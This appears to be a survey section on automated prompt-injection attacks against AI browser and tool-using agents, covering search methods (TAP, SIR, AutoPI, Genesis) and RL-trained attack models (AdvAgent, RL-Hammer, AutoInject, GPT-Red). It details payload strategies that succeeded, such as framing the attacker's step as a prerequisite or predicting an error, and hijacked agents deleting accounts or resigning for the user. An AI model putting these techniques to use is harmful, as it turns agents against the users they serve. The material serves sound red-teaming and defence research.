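Pop-ups attracted twice as many clicks as ordinary content but only slightly more completed attacks. This comparison is rough because ANGLER chose surfaces partly based on earlier results, so the mix of models differs between surfaces. The differences between models were much larger. GPT-4o clicked on 83.3% of pop-ups, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 clicked on 5.4% and 2.3%.

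### Where the time goes

Syros and colleagues timed one successful attack on a GPT-4o agent in detail. The attack aimed to delete a user's forum account, and the whole process took about 15 minutes.

| Part of the process | Minutes and seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting the site and loading its data | 5:22 | 36.4% |
| Running the web agent | 5:08 | 34.8% |
| Rewriting and testing payloads | 2:02 | 13.8% |
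| Coordinating the runs | 1:17 | 8.7% |
| Condensing the records | 0:30 | 3.4% |
| Network proxy | 0:18 | 2.0% |
| Judging the result | 0:14 | 1.6% |
| Ranking the surfaces | 0:05 | 0.6% |

Resets and agent runs took about 70% of the time. The paper describes running the agent as the largest item, but its figures show that resets took slightly longer. The forum has the most data of any application in The Zoo. *Shrinking Visual Web Arena* (Grinstead, 2025) gives the original download size as 49.8 GB. Grinstead reduced it for The Zoo, but restoring the data between runs still takes minutes.

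Ranking the surfaces took only five seconds, but it relied on a practice run whose time the table counts under running the agent. Rewriting and testing payloads took only two minutes because each test needed just one step. Syros and colleagues expect faster models to speed up the whole process. Language models account for only 54.8% of the time, so faster resets would also help. The table covers one success on one site, and an attack that tries several surfaces before succeeding would take longer.

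### Reading the agent's traffic

Almost every stage of MUZZLE requires access to what the agent sends to its model. An outside attacker would have to get this access by first testing attacks on a local copy of the agent. Syros and colleagues assume that this works for both open-source and proprietary agents, because both send these requests over a network.

The assumption is sound for the two scaffolds attacked, BrowserUse and Agent-E, which are open source and run on the user's machine. It is doubtful for agents that run on a provider's servers, because the requests from scaffold to model may never leave the provider's network, and the attacker would then see only the agent's actions. With a browser extension, the attacker may see only part of the request if the extension sends the page to a server that adds instructions before calling the model.

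The attacker must also be able to query the target's model with their own prompts, not just read the traffic, because the single-step test sends edited requests to that model. This is easy if the provider sells access to the model and much harder if the model is available only inside the agent.

Outsiders can still learn much about closed products. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) worked out how several browser agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, label page elements for their models. Three of them numbered the elements in sequence, so an attacker could predict the numbers and plant false ones that made the agent click the wrong thing. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which used random labels. The attack forges page data rather than giving the agent instructions, but it depends on the same kind of knowledge that MUZZLE gets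 from traffic.

An attacker who rehearses on a private copy could also work without the model's private reasoning, which ANGLER doesn't use. ANGLER learns from whether the agent saw the planted content, whether it clicked, and what changed on the site.

### Location and wording tested separately

In their appendix, Syros and colleagues tested how much MUZZLE's choice of location and the wording of its attacks each contribute to success. The attacker's goal was to become a collaborator on a Gitea repository, and the target was GPT-4o with BrowserUse. They switched off the retry loop, combined three ways of choosing a location with three kinds of wording, and ran each combination five times.

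| Location | Plain instruction | WASP's template | MUZZLE's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random page element | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Issue title | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Chosen by MUZZLE | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 diverted, 2 of them completed |

The random choice included buttons and links as well as text boxes. In most of those runs, the agent that was supposed to plant the payload couldn't change the element, so the payload's wording was never tested. The issue title failed because every payload was longer than the site allows. With the retry loop on, the judge should attribute this kind of fault to the location.

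On the surface that MUZZLE chose, its own wording diverted the agent in three of five runs, while the other two wordings never did in ten runs combined. That difference is unlikely to be luck. The exact rates are less reliable, because MUZZLE's first attempts at the same goal with the same agent completed no attacks in five runs of the main experiment but two in the ablation.

The test is weaker evidence of how well MUZZLE chooses a location, because both alternatives were poor. Syros and colleagues picked the title because a real attack on a coding agent had used one, but none of their test payloads could fit there. A tester without MUZZLE would more likely have tried the comment box under the first issue, which the ablation doesn't include.

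## Rewriting an attack after each failure

When MUZZLE attributes a failure to a payload's wording, an attack model has to write a better version. Several methods automate this rewriting as a search. The attack model is an ordinary language model whose weights never change, so information from earlier attempts reaches it only through its prompt, which includes past payloads, scores and notes on what went wrong. A tester can start the search without first training the attack model, but has to run the agent again for nearly every attempt.

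The methods share one loop:

```
notes = starting material (a known attack, a list of techniques, or nothing)
for attempt = 1 to budget:
    payload   = propose(user's task, attacker's goal, notes)
    reset the environment and plant the payload
    record    = run the target agent on the user's task
    if the attacker's goal is reached:
        stop and report success
    diagnosis = read(record)
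    notes     = revise(notes, payload, diagnosis)
report failure within the budget
```

Methods that rewrite an attack after each failure differ mainly in the notes they keep. Some record only payloads and scores, while others record a written explanation of why the agent refused. They also differ in whether they discard the notes at the end of a scenario or carry them over to the next.

A state check can confirm that an attack succeeded, but most early attempts fail, and the check doesn't show which failed payloads came closer to working. Most methods therefore add a judge model, which scores how far the agent complied with the attack or identifies why the attack failed.

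### PAIR, TAP and their adaptation to agents

PAIR and TAP, both from 2023, come from jailbreaking, where the attacker is the user and wants a chatbot to produce forbidden content. In PAIR, the attack model writes a prompt, reads the chatbot's reply and the judge's score, and writes the next prompt. Because PAIR follows a single line of revision, it can use its whole budget refining a poor idea. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) follows several lines at once. In each round it writes variations of every surviving prompt, drops those that have strayed off topic, tries the rest and keeps the best.

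Hijacking an agent is harder than getting a chatbot to write particular text, because the agent has to make specific tool calls with the right arguments. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from June 2026, adapts TAP to this task in AgentDojo, where the target agents call tools rather than drive a browser. After each attempt, the attack model receives the agent's reply, its tool calls, a score from 1 to 10, and standard advice based on the score. The judge model receives only the agent's first response and gives credit for any sign that the agent intends to pursue the attacker's goal.

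Each search starts with three lines of attack. Every round generates three variations of each surviving payload and keeps the best eight. The search ends after five rounds, which allows roughly a hundred payloads, or earlier if the average score passes a threshold.

The paper compares TAP with GCG, which needs access to the target model's weights. GCG places 15 tokens before the attacker's goal and 15 after it, then swaps tokens over 800 steps with 256 candidates each. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which swaps would make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the goal. The resulting text usually looks like gibberish.

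The test set has 80 scenarios, made from five user tasks and four attacker goals in each of AgentDojo's four environments. Each method ran four independent searches, and each resulting payload was then tested in six new runs per scenario. The attack success rate (ASR) below is the share of runs in which a state check confirmed the attacker's goal. Some searches produced a payload for a single scenario. Others used 18 training scenarios to search for a universal wording that would work with any attacker goal inserted into it.

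| Method | Attack model | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one scenario | none | 23.0% | under 1% |
| GCG, universal | none | 24.1% | under 1% |
| TAP, one scenario | GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 2.8% |
| TAP, universal | GPT-5-mini | 10.7% | 0.4% |
| TAP, one scenario | GPT-5 | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | GPT-5 | 45.2% | 4.7% |

GCG can't run on GPT-5, whose weights are private, so its GPT-5 results come from strings developed on small open models. On Qwen3-4B, it had full access to the model and still did much worse than TAP. The gradients may have contributed nothing, since in two of the four environments a version that chose its swaps at random succeeded in about 33% of runs, compared with about 25% for the version that used gradients. GCG was also slower. On an H200 GPU, a search for one scenario took GCG about 1.5 hours and TAP 0.6 hours. A universal attack took GCG 21.9 hours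 and TAP 2.4 hours.

TAP's results depend heavily on the attack model. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 raised the success rate of single-scenario attacks on Qwen3-4B by about a fifth, but more than quadrupled that of universal attacks. A tester whose weak attack model fails to find a universal wording could therefore wrongly conclude that none exists.

More scenarios were also vulnerable on GPT-5 than the low averages suggest. With four searches, the universal attack worked at least once in 30% of scenarios, and the single-scenario attack in about 14%. But the universal attack never worked on GPT-5 in the travel environment, which the search had not used for training.

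Against Qwen3-4B, a payload that claimed authority and ordered the agent to drop its task often worked on the first or second try. GPT-5 usually ignored such orders. The payloads that succeeded against it were either disguised as a document the user had asked about, with the attacker's details in the expected places, or described the attacker's step as necessary for the user's task. Even then, GPT-5 often asked the user for more details before acting. Telling it not to ask questions didn't reliably prevent this, and the attack ends there if the attacker has no way to answer.

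TAP has two further weaknesses that are unrelated to the target's defences. Its judge recognised every payload that worked, but only 52.3% of the payloads it marked as successful achieved the attacker's goal on Qwen3-4B, and only 29.4% on GPT-5. TAP also ends its search when a payload scores highly, so it can stop at one that doesn't work.

The attack model may also refuse to help. With GPT-5-mini as the attack model, about 47% of searches ended with a refusal or an empty payload, and some payloads contained a warning to the target that they were an attack. Describing the work as a defensive test and penalising payloads that the target refused cut the share of empty payloads and refusals to about 23%.

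### Pools of attacks that change and combine

PAIR and TAP start each scenario with no record of earlier ones. AgentVigil, an attack system from 2025, instead keeps a shared pool of attacks. According to Xiong and colleagues, it mutates attacks from this pool and rewards those that work across many tasks. It chooses the next attack to mutate using Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that favours options with good results but reserves some attempts for rarely tried ones.

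AgentVigil improves its attacks using scores rather than a written diagnosis of each failure, so it doesn't need access to the agent's reasoning. Each attempt requires a mutation and an agent run. But a low score doesn't show whether the agent missed the payload, distrusted its author or got lost afterwards, so it may not indicate what to change.

*Genesis* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps a library of strategies for attacking web agents. Each entry contains a strategy, written in words or as a short program that transforms the payload, along with the task it came from and a score. For a new task, it retrieves the ten entries from the most similar past tasks. It asks a language model to alter the strategies that scored below 5 and combine those that scored above 5. The attack model then uses the old and new strategies to write a payload.

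An attempt scores 10 if the agent's action exactly matches the one the attacker wanted. Otherwise, a judge model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and scores the attempt from 1 to 9. Another model call turns the attempt into a new library entry, so each attempt adds several model calls to the agent's own.

Genesis's attacker can edit a page's code and hide text from human readers, which an ordinary commenter can't do. It only needs to cause a single wrong action, such as buying stock B when the user asked for stock A. Zhang and colleagues built the library on 240 tasks and tested it on 600 others, with up to ten attempts each. The figures below are attack success rates within those ten attempts (ASR@10).

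| Model | SeeAct agent | WebExperT agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.9% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 20.3% |

Each model ran both the target agent and the attack, so the differences between rows reflect how well the model attacks as well as how well it resists attacks.

Much of Genesis's advantage came from experience it had stored before the test. When it started with an empty library, its success rate against SeeAct fell from 53.0% to 44.5% with GPT-4o and from 24.0% to 19.3% with GPT-5. These rates are close to the 43.6% and 20.0% reached by AdvAgent, whose attack model learns by reinforcement before the test and doesn't adapt during it.

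The form of that experience seems less important. When Zhang and colleagues removed the scores, and with them the steps that use scores to alter and combine strategies, the success rate with GPT-4o against SeeAct fell to 35.1%. When they stored the agent's complete responses in place of the scores, it recovered to 50.8%, almost as high as with the full evolutionary procedure.

### Learning from refusals

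The SIR attacker still succeeded against recent desktop agents when RedTeamCUA's fixed template had almost stopped working. It starts with eleven handwritten principles, such as describing the attacker's step as a prerequisite, hiding it among legitimate steps, or matching the tone of the surrounding comments. Its attack model, Grok-4.3, drafts a forum comment, rewrites it using a few of these principles, and removes conspicuous wording.

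If the attempt fails, Grok-4.3 reads a digest of about 650 tokens containing the payload, the agent's visible reasoning, any errors the agent encountered, and its final action. The model then identifies the probable obstacle, such as the agent's distrust of the comment's author or caution about a sensitive file, and proposes a new principle to get past it. SIR keeps the five best lessons in a library that all scenarios share.

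In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 first rejected a comment but later hit an error the comment had predicted. The correct prediction made the agent more willing to accept the harmful step as a fix. The attack model could apply this lesson to other installation tasks without reusing the original comment.

Xiong and colleagues gave SIR up to ten agent runs on each of their 50 RedTeamCUA forum cases. An attack again counted as a success only if the agent both carried out the attacker's goal and completed the user's task. They compared SIR with three other attacks and with a version of SIR that had the same number of attempts but kept no lessons.

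| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template, one run | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| StepJack, one run | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| MUZZLE, limited to one comment | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| SIR without lessons | 34% | 10% | 8% |
| SIR | 54% | 24% | 28% |

StepJack splits the attacker's goal into harmless-looking steps across linked posts and refines them before the target sees any. The adapted MUZZLE had ten agent runs, as SIR did, but it rewrote each comment separately and couldn't use its search for better locations.

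With 50 cases per model, the rates are imprecise. The 95% intervals for SIR are 40% to 67% on Opus 4.6, 14% to 37% on Opus 4.8 and 18% to 42% on Gemini. Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement of SIR without lessons over the template to better wording, since repeating the template would only plant the same text again. But an agent can respond differently to the same text each time, so some of the improvement may come from SIR having ten runs and the template only one. Comparing the two versions of SIR is fairer because both had the same limit on attempts. The lessons added ten successful cases on Opus 4.6, seven on Opus 4.8 and ten on Gemini.

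The lessons often helped on SIR's first attempt at a case. On Opus 4.6, the 27 successful attacks took an average of 1.2 attempts, so at least 21 of them worked on the first attempt. Any lessons used in those 21 came from failures on other cases. The averages on Opus 4.8 and Gemini were 3.2 and 2.7 attempts, which gave SIR more chances to revise its attack within a case.

Xiong and colleagues then froze the library and gave SIR one attempt at each of 50 new cases, in which the user wanted to install a different piece of software. With the lessons, success rose from 28% to 48% on Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% on Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% on Gemini. These cases used the same forum and the same kind of comment, so they don't show whether the lessons would work on a shop or a calendar. Results may also depend on the order of the cases, because each failure changes the library for the next case.

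Running the agent accounts for nearly all the cost. An attempt costs about $3 on Opus 4.6, $5 on Opus 4.8 and $0.50 on Gemini. Writing a payload costs about $0.02, and analysing a failure costs about $0.20. Based on the reported success rates and average number of attempts, the test on Opus 4.8 would have needed about 420 agent runs, or about $2,100.

SIR had the most trouble getting agents to send data out. It succeeded in two of ten such cases on Opus 4.6 and in one of ten on each of the other models. On Opus 4.8 it also failed in all six cases that involved changing permissions. The analysis can also be wrong about what to learn from a failed run, since the agent doesn't always refuse in one. In three runs on Opus 4.6, the agent achieved the attacker's goal but not the user's, which is a failure under SIR's rule.

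### Working through a catalogue

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) supplies its attack model with a taxonomy, PIAtlas, rather than relying on the model to generate new approaches. PIAtlas classifies injections by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of the injection's goal or location. It has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The classes follow a simplified account of how a model decides whether to obey a piece of text.

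| What the attacker changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the text registers as a command, and how important it seems | 7 | 26 |
| The apparent source | 5 | 14 |
| How easily a filter or model can read it | 8 | 29 |
| The reason to comply | 7 | 32 |
| The situation, such as a role or a fiction | 4 | 13 |
| The form of the answer | 3 | 18 |

AutoPI begins with one known attack if the tester has a suitable one. It then goes through the taxonomy, starting with the techniques that Damianakis and Psounis judged most promising and leaving disguised or encoded text until near the end. For each sub-technique, the attack model writes one short payload, using the definition, an example, the user's task, the attacker's goal, and the text that will surround the payload.

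If nothing works, AutoPI writes up to three variants of each failed payload. A judge model chooses from a fixed list of reasons for failure, such as "ignored as data", and adds one factual sentence without suggesting a remedy. The attack model must find a different angle within the same sub-technique, and it is given its recent failures so that it doesn't repeat them. The opening attack, the sweep and the variants add up to at most 1 + 132 + (3 × 132) = 529 attempts per scenario.

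AutoPI needs the result of the state check and the visible record of the run as feedback, but not the agent's private reasoning. Damianakis and Psounis tested it on tool-using agents, including AgentDojo's, but not in a browser. With Qwen3.6-35B as target, attack model and judge, each attempt took about 0.6 GPU-seconds, excluding idle time. The full AgentDojo test took about 96 GPU-hours for 305,400 attempts.

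Each payload in the sweep uses one sub-technique, while the typical handwritten injection combines three techniques from two classes. The sweep could therefore miss an attack that works only when it combines a false source, a plausible reason and a particular form of answer. AutoPI also can't move a payload that the agent never reads.

### Refining a near miss or changing technique

After a failure, the attack model can reword the same technique or try another. Suppose a technique has a 30% chance of being able to break the agent at all and, if it can, each new wording has a 20% chance of working. The first attempt then has a 6% chance of success. If it fails, the technique is less likely to be one that can break the agent, so the next wording has a 5.1% chance. After four failures the chance is 3.0%, while an untried technique with the same starting odds still has a 6% chance.

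In this simple model, a plain failure is always a reason to switch techniques. Refining the attack makes sense only if the technique looked better than the alternatives from the start, or if the record shows that the attempt came close, as when the agent began the attacker's task and stopped at the last form. If the agent dismissed the comment without acting, there is no such sign unless its reasoning reveals an objection that another wording could meet.

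Near misses are hard to recognise, though. TAP's judge often scored failed attacks as successes, and in WASP the template that was better at diverting o1 achieved the attacker's goal less often. A search guided by partial scores may therefore find payloads that are better at starting an attack but no more likely to complete it.

To explain the choice, Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that each technique has its own region of working payloads, and that small edits rarely cross the gaps between regions. Refinement explores one region thoroughly, while a sweep samples them all. AgentDojo comes with a strong opening attack. Refining that attack for 529 attempts broke 67.0% of scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B, while the sweep with its variants broke 42.9% but found a wider range of working techniques. On another benchmark, where the same opening attack broke none of the 41 scenarios, refining it broke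 12 and the sweep broke 14. That difference is small, but it is consistent with refinement depending on a good starting point.

Four independent TAP searches against GPT-5 together broke many more scenarios than a single search did on average. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* therefore proposes that starting new searches may be a better use of computing time than running one search for longer.

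Each attempt takes longer against a web agent. At the 94 seconds per run that ANGLER reported, one pass through AutoPI's taxonomy would take about three and a half hours for a single scenario, and all 529 attempts would take almost 14 hours. A tester with SIR's limit of ten runs could try fewer than a tenth of the sub-techniques, even without refining any.

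## Training a model to write attacks

The searches described so far don't change the attack model's weights, so each new scenario requires more runs of the agent. A tester can instead train the attack model, updating its weights so that it becomes more likely to write payloads like those that worked. Most of the computation then happens before the test.

Reinforcement learning trains the attack model in a repeated cycle. The model receives a description of the scenario and writes a payload, the tester runs the target agent on it, and a program or judge model returns a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. AdvAgent and OpenAI's attacker for its Atlas browser were trained on feedback from web agents. RL-Hammer, AutoInject and Climbing the Hill used agents that call tools, so their success rates don't apply directly to a browser.

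### Preference training on frozen pages

*AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that receives a web page's code and writes a short instruction to hide in a field that the browser doesn't display, such as a label for screen readers. The instruction is meant to change one value in the agent's next action. If the user wants to buy Microsoft shares, for example, the attacker wants the agent to type NVIDIA into the same box. The instruction has a placeholder for that value, so the attacker can switch to another company later without more training. The work dates from 2024, and its targets are now obsolete.

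To collect training data, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten instructions for each of 240 tasks. They tried these on the agent and sorted them into successes and failures. They first trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, to imitate the successes. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares a successful instruction q⁺ with a failed one q⁻ for the same page h. It minimises the average of

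−log σ( β · [ log( π(q⁺|h) / π₀(q⁺|h) ) − log( π(q⁻|h) / π₀(q⁻|h) ) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an instruction, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made after the imitation stage. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the successful instruction more than that of the failed one.

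On 200 new tasks, attacks from a model trained only by imitation succeeded 69.5% of the time against an agent using GPT-4V, and adding DPO raised this to 97.5%. The failed examples used in DPO helped because small differences in wording could decide whether an attack worked. In one pair, changing "you" to "I" turned a failed attack into a successful one.

The pages came from Mind2Web, a collection of saved snapshots of real websites. Snapshots don't respond to clicks, so Xu and colleagues tested single steps and counted a success when the agent's next action exactly matched the one the attacker wanted. The 97.5% success rate doesn't show whether the agent would have reached that page by itself, noticed the wrong company before confirming, or completed the purchase. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain that web agents at the time rarely finished whole tasks.

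Their attacker can also edit the site's own code and knows which box the agent will use next. That knowledge matters because an attack's success depends partly on where the instruction sits relative to the box. When Xu and colleagues took attacks that had worked and moved the instruction from after the box to before it, only 71.0% still succeeded, and only 26.0% did on finance sites.

AdvAgent's attack model also never learned from its own attempts. All its feedback was on instructions that GPT-4 had written, so it could learn which of those worked but couldn't test new ones.

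### Learning from its own attempts

Many later methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the attack model learns from payloads it has just written. For each scenario it writes a group of K payloads, and the tester tries each one on the target. If payload i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes payloads with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one payload in a group of eight works, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attack model learns nothing about which payloads are better.

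If each payload has a chance s of working, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

With groups of eight, this is 83% when s is 20%, about 8% when s is 1%, and 0.8% when s is 0.1%. Nearly all runs are therefore wasted when the target rarely fails.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes RL-Hammer, which trains Llama-3.1-8B to write attacks. The attack model receives only the attacker's goal, written as a plain request, and rewrites it as a payload. A program checks whether the target then calls the right tool with the right details. When trained with plain GRPO, the attack model reached a success rate of about 60% against an undefended Llama model, but its success rate stayed near zero against targets trained to resist injection.

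Training on the easy target first and then on GPT-4o didn't solve the problem, because the attack model settled on tricks that worked only on the easy target and earned almost no reward on GPT-4o. But partway through the easy training, some of its payloads had also worked on a tougher model, so Wen and colleagues trained against both targets at once. A payload earns a reward of 1 if it works on both, α if it works only on the tough target, and 1 − α if it works only on the easy one. The attack model can then keep improving on the easy target until it finds a payload that works on both.

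They also removed GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the original language model, because the penalty slowed learning and weakened the attacks. They changed the reward too, giving it only to payloads placed between two required markers, because without this rule the attack model sometimes produced endless, repetitive text.

Wen and colleagues tested RL-Hammer on InjecAgent, where the target makes a single decision with only two tools available. When trained against the model under test, RL-Hammer succeeded in 98% of cases on GPT-4o, 77% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 72% on GPT-5. The paper states that it succeeded in at least 80% of cases on every target, but its own results contradict this. On AgentDojo, which has longer tasks and more tools, the rates were 51% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates are closer to the maximum than they look, because the two models completed the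 attacker's goal in only 63% and 40% of cases when the user asked for it directly.

Training an attack model takes many attempts. RL-Hammer's settings were 310 training goals, eight payloads per goal and 40 passes through the data, which makes about 99,000 payloads. InjecAgent needs only a short exchange with the target to test each payload. A web agent that took 94 seconds per run, as ANGLER's did, would need about 108 days to test them one after another, not counting resets. Many runs can go in parallel, but the total running time probably helps explain why researchers have mostly trained these attack models on tool-calling tests.

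Researchers who study defences now use RL-Hammer as an adaptive test. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains a separate attack model against each target for 20 passes, using five A100 GPUs, and tracks the success rate during training. This shows how quickly the attack model learns to beat a defence, which a final score alone would not show.

### Getting a signal from two failures

AutoInject gives the attack model some reward even when every payload fails. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, compare each new payload with the best one so far and estimate the probability that the new one is more effective. The reward is

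R = α · (attack succeeded) + β · (user's task completed) + γ · (estimated probability that the new payload is better).

Two failed payloads can now earn different rewards, which gives GRPO a training signal. The estimate is still only a model's prediction, and γ changes during training to keep the estimate from outweighing real successes. The term for the user's task is optional because an attacker on a live site usually can't tell whether the agent completed it.

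AutoInject's attack model has only 1.5 billion parameters. Given the user's task and the attacker's goal, it writes text to add to the end of a fixed, plain instruction. In the main tests, AutoInject trains the model separately on each scenario for up to 260 attempts, stopping early if the agent completes both the attacker's goal and the user's task. This per-scenario training resembles the searches in the previous section, except that it updates the model's weights instead of keeping notes.

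Chen and colleagues removed the training and the comparisons in turn and measured attack success on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

| Version of AutoInject | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without comparisons | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

On GPT-4.1-nano, choosing the best of many attempts by an untrained attack model worked almost as well as the complete method. On GPT-5-nano, training and comparisons together doubled the success rate. An evolutionary search with the same attack model, comparison model and budget reached 13.9% on GPT-5-nano, so the complete method's advantage didn't come from extra attempts.

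In the main AgentDojo test, GPT-5-nano oddly completed more of its users' tasks under attack (90.2%) than without an attack (80.4%). Chen and colleagues attribute this to AutoInject's reward for completing the user's task. Selection may explain more of it, because AutoInject tries many payloads and keeps one that leaves the user's task intact. In the banking test, the agent completed 87.5% of user tasks both under the full method and under a version with neither training nor comparisons.

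### Settling on one style

Rewarding only success doesn't train the attack model to vary its payloads. RL-Hammer usually settled on one pattern and used it for every goal. In one run, it put the same polite sentences before and after each request. An attacker could have reused those sentences without the model. AutoInject also kept producing one odd string of words, which worked in up to 70 scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues trace this string to examples in the attack model's prompt.

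Wen and colleagues tried to get more variety by rewarding payloads that differed in wording, in meaning or according to a judge model. Each reward lowered the measure of similarity it targeted, and the attacks still succeeded in at least 97% of cases. But when they read the payloads, they found that the strategy had stayed the same. The attack model changed capital letters and swapped words when rewarded for different wording, and put an irrelevant question before the same request when rewarded for different meaning. Those questions also misled the judge model, whose similarity score dropped from 0.96 to 0.01.

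Training runs with different random starting points did converge on different strategies. Training several attack models may therefore produce variety more reliably than these rewards do, although each additional model requires another full run.

The style also depends on the defence the attack model trains against. *Heads of Security* (2026) prints payloads from two RL-Hammer attack models that had the same goals but trained against different defences. The model trained against SecAlign, which teaches a model to ignore injected instructions, wrote long payloads that kept repeating the request. The model trained against the paper's own defence wrote shorter payloads claiming that the agent already had the necessary permissions. In these examples, the attacks on SecAlign worked and the others failed. A tester who trained only one attack model would have missed one of these styles.

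An attack model that settles on a style too early can also stop learning. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) explains that when successes are rare, the model copies the few payloads that worked. Its output becomes more uniform, and it is less likely to find a better approach. Once the payloads in a group are almost identical, they tend to earn the same reward, and learning stops.

PISmith counters this with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The bonus is largest when few payloads succeed, and it switches off when entropy rises above a cap, because too much randomness produces incoherent text. PISmith also multiplies the advantage of rare successes, by up to five in the paper's example, so that the many failures don't outweigh them.

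Yin and colleagues tested these changes on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injection, using 13 sets of question-answering and document tasks, none of which involved agents. Plain GRPO succeeded in 5% of attempts. Adding only the multiplier raised this to 9%, adding only the entropy bonus raised it to 57%, and adding both raised it to 87%. The final payloads could still share one strategy, because these figures don't measure variety.

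More varied training tasks also helped. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, an attack model trained only on office tasks succeeded within ten attempts in 38% of cases. Adding AgentDyn's tasks about code repositories to the training raised this to 75%.

### A series of tougher targets

Training that multiplies successful attacks can't help if no attack succeeds. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin et al., 2026) trained attack models with PISmith and RL-Hammer directly against GPT-5.6 Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6 Terra. Both methods scored 0.0% on AgentDyn, even with ten attempts per case.

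The solution is a curriculum in which the tasks stay the same but the target models get harder to attack. A small attack model, Qwen3-4B, trains first against GPT-5-nano, then Luna and finally Terra, starting each later stage with the weights from the previous one. Its prompt contains the user's request, the attacker's goal and a description of where the payload will appear. The reward is 1 or 0, and every stage uses PISmith for training.

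The attack model has to succeed against the next target at least occasionally, or the new stage will also start without any reward. Before each stage, the tester therefore freezes the attack model, tries it on the training tasks with the candidate targets, and picks the most robust target against which any attack works.

After training against GPT-5-nano alone, the attack model failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra. Adding the Luna stage raised its success rate to 1.9%, which would be of little use to an attacker but gave the model enough successes to learn from. Training against Terra then raised the rate on the same tasks to 29.2%.

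An easy first target can be a poor choice even if the attack model learns to beat it. When Yin and colleagues started with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano, the attack model earned almost no reward against Luna afterwards. They show why by comparing payloads that different versions of the attack model wrote for one scenario. After training on GPT-4o-mini, the model wrote in capital letters and cancelled the user's task, which robust models learn to reject. After GPT-5-nano, it kept the user's task and added the attacker's step as a requirement, with warnings about what would happen otherwise. After Luna, it dropped most of the pressure and described a new workflow. After Terra, it wrote a still shorter payload that turned the user's request into a list of steps, starting with the attacker's.

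The prompt had specified text that sounded authoritative and urgent, so the calmer style came from the rewards. This is only one scenario, but GPT-5 also resisted open commands in the TAP tests.

Each stage needs many queries to a more expensive model. Yin and colleagues couldn't afford a stage against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust of the family. For a tester limited to a few runs, a search may be the better choice. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares several attacks on tool-using agents, allowing each the same small number of target runs. Its own method, which has a language model revise payloads over six rounds, succeeded in 52.4% of cases against undefended agents, compared with 23.1% for the best of four earlier attacks, which included RL-Hammer and PISmith. The margin was much smaller against some defences, and against one of them PISmith did equally well.

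### OpenAI's internal attackers

OpenAI can train attack models on a much larger scale than university researchers can, and it can read the private reasoning of its own agents. It has described two projects to train attack models, and the results below are its own figures.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a model that the company trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The model could send a draft attack to a simulator, which ran the agent against it and returned a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. This included reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to users, and the company considers this access an advantage over outside attackers. The model could revise and test a draft several times before choosing a final version, so it learned from what went wrong with each draft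 as well as through changes to its weights during training.

In one attack the model found, a planted email told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI reported that other attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and that some strategies had not appeared in its human red-teaming. It used the attacks to train a new version of the agent and had released it to all Atlas users by the time of the post. The post gives no success rates for the attack model or for the agent before and after this training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

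OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a more general attack model that learned through self-play, training alongside a varied group of defender models. GPT-Red received a reward when it caused a valid failure, such as a successful injection. The defenders received a reward for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so they couldn't succeed by refusing everything. Each training scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as a banner on a web page, the body of an email or part of a file.

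Self-play also deals with scarce reward, because GPT-Red could start against weak defenders that improved as it did. A curriculum also moves from weak to tougher targets, but it uses a fixed series of models, while self-play produces tougher ones as training goes on. OpenAI argues that the improving defenders forced GPT-Red to find more varied attacks, but it published no measure of variety. OpenAI says it used as much compute as for some of its largest post-training runs (those after a model's initial training on text), but gives no number.

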